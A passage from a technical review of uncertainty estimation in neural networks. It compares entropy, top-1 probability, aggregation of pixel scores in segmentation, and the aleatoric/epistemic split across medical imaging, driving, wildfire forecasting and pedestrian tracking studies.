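The experiments by Bernhardt and colleagues also include an exception to the rule that entropy and top-1 probability are equivalent with two classes. For pneumonia and eye disease, they set the decision threshold to give 20% false positives instead of using 0.5. If the threshold is 0.3, scans with disease probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 are both classified as diseased, but the first classification has a 65% chance of being wrong and the second has a 35% chance. Both scans have an entropy of 0.65 nats and a largest class probability of 0.65, so neither score distinguishes them. The probability of the predicted class does, since it is 0.35 for the first scan and 0.65 for the second. They used this probability and left entropy out of these two tasks.

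### One score for a whole image

In segmentation, every pixel gets its own uncertainty score. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists per-pixel top-1 probability and softmax entropy among the first methods for detecting unknown objects on the road. In medical imaging, a doctor reviews a whole scan, so a system that refers uncertain scans to a doctor has to combine thousands of pixel scores into one.

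Here are four ways to do this for two 100-pixel images. Image A has an uncertainty of 0.05 in every pixel. Image B has an uncertainty of 1 in five adjacent pixels and 0 elsewhere.

| Combined score | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all pixels | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of the most uncertain five-pixel patch | 0.05 | 1 |
| Average of pixels above 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the top 10% of pixels | 0.05 | 0.5 |

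The usual choice is to average uncertainty over all pixels, but the average can be the same whether the network is slightly uncertain across the whole image or very uncertain in one small region. Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, found averaging suboptimal in tests on ten datasets.

The alternatives also have faults. The average of the scores above a threshold can fall when uncertainty rises. If one pixel has a score of 0.9 and nine have 0.4, the average above 0.5 is 0.9, but raising the nine to 0.6 lowers it to 0.63. The average of the top 10% depends on how much background the picture includes. Cropping 50 certain pixels from image B doubles this average from 0.5 to 1, although the uncertain region is the same. Summing the scores of all pixels is no better for a single object. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*, found that the sum mostly reflects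 the object's size on scans of lung nodules.

Guarino and colleagues found that no single method was best on all the datasets they tested. They therefore calculated several combined scores for each image, including some that measure whether the uncertainty forms clusters or follows edges. They fit a probability distribution to the scores of familiar images and flagged images whose scores were unlikely under it. This approach performed well on many datasets, but it requires a set of images known to be familiar.

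How pixel uncertainties are combined into a score for the whole image can matter more than the choice between top-1 probability and entropy. Kahl and colleagues trained networks on street scenes from a video game and tested whether their uncertainty was higher on real streets. An ensemble's predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 when summed over the image and 0.33 when taken from the most uncertain patch. For a single network's top-1 probability, the AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.33.

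An AUROC of 0.33 means the familiar game scenes usually scored higher than the real streets. Guarino and colleagues, who used the same two image sets, offer a likely reason: uncertainty in the game scenes is high but confined to small regions, such as the front of the player's own car. The most uncertain patch of a familiar scene can therefore score higher than any patch of a real street.

The best method also varied across the lung scans. When the ensemble was trained on benign nodules and had to detect malignant ones, its entropy had an AUROC of 0.91 with the most uncertain patch and 0.72 with a threshold. For nodules with an unfamiliar texture, the threshold was better, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.55 for the patch.

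### From simulated shapes to lung scans

Kahl and colleagues also tested whether the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty carries over from simulated images to real ones. They created three-dimensional images of spheres and introduced aleatoric uncertainty by blurring the borders and simulating three annotators who drew the outline at different distances from the centre. They introduced epistemic uncertainty by testing the networks on objects with new shapes, colours and positions.

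The real images were CT scans of lung nodules that four people had outlined, and the street scenes. The table gives results for ensembles of five networks. The second and third columns show how strongly each estimate correlates, pixel by pixel, with disagreement among annotators. The last three give AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images by their most uncertain patch.

| Images | Expected entropy and annotators | Mutual information and annotators | Predictive entropy, AUROC | Expected entropy, AUROC | Mutual information, AUROC |
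|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, clear borders | – | – | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Simulated, some blurred borders | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Lung nodules, new texture | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Lung nodules, malignant | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Street scenes | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

On the simulated images, the split works much as the theory predicts. Any of the three scores detects new objects if no borders are blurred, but only mutual information still detects them if some familiar images are ambiguous, as Mukhoti and colleagues argued from their ambiguous digits.

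The split is much weaker on the lung scans. Mutual information matches the annotators' disagreement nearly as well as expected entropy does, probably because the annotators mostly disagree at the borders of nodules, where the networks also disagree. Mutual information has no advantage over predictive entropy for malignant nodules. It does better than predictive entropy for the new texture, but that test used only 42 familiar nodules and 20 unfamiliar ones.

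The results on street scenes seem to show that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated on real images, but the ambiguity in these scenes is artificial. Kahl and colleagues randomly replaced the labels of five classes, such as "car" and "road", with a second version of the class a third of the time. The two estimates are hardest to tell apart on the lung scans, the only images in the study with natural ambiguity.

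The same experiments are also relevant to a dispute about test-time augmentation, which runs one network on several altered copies of an image and compares the answers. Two earlier papers held that it measures aleatoric uncertainty, and a third that it measures epistemic uncertainty. Kahl and colleagues agree with the third paper. They argue that training teaches a network to give the same answer for altered copies of familiar images, so disagreement suggests that the image is unfamiliar. With four copies of each street scene, mutual information across the copies had an AUROC of 0.93, slightly above the ensemble's 0.91, and required training only one network instead of five. On the lung scans, it was somewhat less accurate than the ensemble.

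### Catching failed segmentations

A segmentation is rarely entirely right or wrong, so studies of failure usually measure its quality with the Dice score. This is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. Two regions of 100 pixels that share 80 have a Dice score of 0.8. The risk in a risk-coverage curve is then one minus the Dice score.

On ordinary street scenes with summed pixel scores, Kahl and colleagues found an AURC of 0.242 for a single network's top-1 probability, 0.240 for the ensemble's predictive entropy and 0.241 for its expected entropy. Mutual information was worse, at 0.257. As in classification, the single network's top-1 probability required the least compute and performed nearly as well as the best score.

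*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) used six collections of brain, heart, prostate, lung and kidney scans. In most of them, test images came from other hospitals or scanners, or differed from the training images in other ways. Average pixel entropy was usually among the worst scores for detecting failures. The best overall was the average Dice score between the segmentations of each pair of networks in an ensemble, where low agreement indicated failure. On the kidney and Covid-19 scans, its AURC was more than 0.1 lower than that of average entropy from a single network.

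Disagreement between models succeeded here, though it added little for classifiers. Part of the gain comes from the ensemble's better segmentations, which themselves lower AURC, but pairwise Dice also beat the same ensemble's average entropy. Dice depends only on the outlined regions, so a large, certain background can't dilute it. Its advantage may therefore come as much from how it combines pixels as from measuring disagreement. The result doesn't seem to come from using the Dice formula to define failure as well, because Zenk and colleagues found a similar ranking of methods when they measured failure by the distance between outlines.

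The networks can all agree and still be wrong. On one kidney scan, they all outlined the same masses outside the kidneys, so the score did not flag the error.

Zenk and colleagues also tested the Mahalanobis distance from the training scans. It was the best method on most datasets for detecting scans from a different source, but not for detecting failures.

For driving scenes, Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, compared a plain network with sampling methods that used the same trained weights. The plain network was adequate for some tasks. Sampling brought large gains in some settings and losses in others, depending on the dataset and architecture. They also treated predictions from earlier video frames as an ensemble, which in many cases was not worthwhile. The plain network is worth including as a baseline in every local test, because results from one dataset or network are weak evidence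 about another.

### Correlated estimates in wildfire forecasting

Two recent applied studies report opposite results on whether aleatoric and epistemic estimates carry separate information. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* found rank correlations between the two estimates of 0.912 for a network with a learned distribution over its weights, 0.766 for a deep ensemble and 0.741 for Monte Carlo dropout. The network uses 45 days of weather, vegetation and other measurements, some from satellites, to predict whether a fire will start in a given square kilometre of the Mediterranean region, so it is a time-series model and not an image classifier.

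Both estimates are variances of the predicted fire probability $p$. The aleatoric one is the variance across noisy draws of the logits, and the epistemic one is the variance across sampled models. A small change in the gap between the two logits changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

$$\text{aleatoric} \approx p^2(1-p)^2\, s_a^2, \qquad \text{epistemic} \approx p^2(1-p)^2\, s_e^2,$$

where $s_a^2$ and $s_e^2$ are the variances of that gap due to noise and to differences between models. The shared factor is 0.0001 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.0625 at $p = 0.5$, more than 600 times as large. Both estimates are therefore tiny for clear cases and much larger for doubtful ones, even if the noise and the differences between models are unrelated. The high correlation could come largely from this factor.

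The study argues that the two estimates become complementary in difficult cases. In the most uncertain quarter of cases, the rank correlation was −0.56 for the network with learned weight distributions and −0.64 for the ensemble, though it stayed at 0.38 for dropout. (The table's labels describe this subset as the most uncertain quarter, while the text describes removing the most uncertain cases.)

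Selecting cases by total uncertainty can by itself produce a negative correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, because the total is their sum. If two independent numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, their correlation is exactly −0.5 in the quarter of cases with the largest sum, and the same in the quarter with the smallest. The negative correlations are therefore poor evidence that the models learned to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

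The forecasts for longer periods are better evidence. As the lead time grew from one day to ten, average aleatoric uncertainty rose and average epistemic uncertainty barely changed. This fits the theory, because older measurements contain less information about the forecast day, while each model had the same number of training examples. Like the experiments by de Jong and colleagues, this result concerns averages and doesn't establish that the split is right for any single case.

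Total uncertainty was useful for deciding which forecasts to trust. Setting aside the most uncertain 20% of cases raised the best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.785 to about 0.86. But the share of fires among the remaining cases fell as more were removed, so the cases set aside were disproportionately fires, which matter most. AUROC for detecting errors was 0.809 for the best model and 0.781 for a version without the aleatoric part. For the ensemble and dropout, including the aleatoric part slightly lowered AUROC. The comparison omits top-1 probability, so it doesn't establish that either variance was worth computing for this purpose.

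### Uncorrelated estimates in pedestrian tracking

In *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of only 0.048 between their estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They used 21,324 pedestrian detections from MOT17, a set of videos for testing programs that track several people at once. They calculate both estimates from a network's features instead of its probabilities, which avoids the shared factor in the wildfire study.

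The aleatoric estimate is the Mahalanobis distance between a detection's features and the average features of a reference set. The epistemic estimate is a weighted sum of three measures: how few examples have similar features, how few directions those examples vary in, and how much the detection's features change from layer to layer.

Kumar and colleagues chose the weights partly to reduce the score's correlation with the aleatoric estimate. Over 24 combinations of network and dataset, the absolute correlation averaged 0.23 with equal weights and 0.047 with the chosen weights, though another table in the paper, for two of the three datasets, has values up to 0.197. Such weights can remove a correlation without improving what the score measures. For example, if two equally variable components correlate at 0.3 and −0.3 with the aleatoric estimate, their average has zero correlation with it,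 whatever the components measure.

The estimates may also be mislabelled. Kumar and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance as a sign of blur, occlusion and other flaws in the image. Zenk and colleagues used it to detect scans from unfamiliar sources, and Mucsányi and colleagues treated it as a specialised epistemic score. A blurred pedestrian and a sharp image of an unfamiliar object can both have features far from the average. A low correlation between the estimates could mean that the split is correct, that the labels are swapped, or that one estimate is mostly noise.

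Kumar and colleagues also found that, on one video, their aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.48 with how badly the predicted box fitted the pedestrian, while their epistemic estimate hardly varied with the quality of the box. The aleatoric estimate is therefore more useful for finding bad boxes. But a box can fit badly because the network is weak or because the image is poor, so the correlation doesn't show that the error is irreducible. The epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 for the smallest version of one detector to 0.24 for the largest, as one would expect if larger networks have learned more. However, the weights of its three parts also changed between versions, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. A more direct test would check whether blurring familiar images raises only the aleatoric estimate, and whether sharp images of unfamiliar objects raise only the epistemic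 one.

Kumar and colleagues trained a controller to choose among five detectors of different sizes for each video frame, moving to a larger one when epistemic uncertainty was high but not when only aleatoric uncertainty was. Compared with always using the largest detector, this reduced the average number of active weights by 58.2%, with almost no loss in bounding-box quality. A controller that used total uncertainty reduced it by 44.6%, but the comparison doesn't include its accuracy. Always using the medium-sized detector would have reduced it by 62%, but they report that this detector did badly on videos with a lot of variation.
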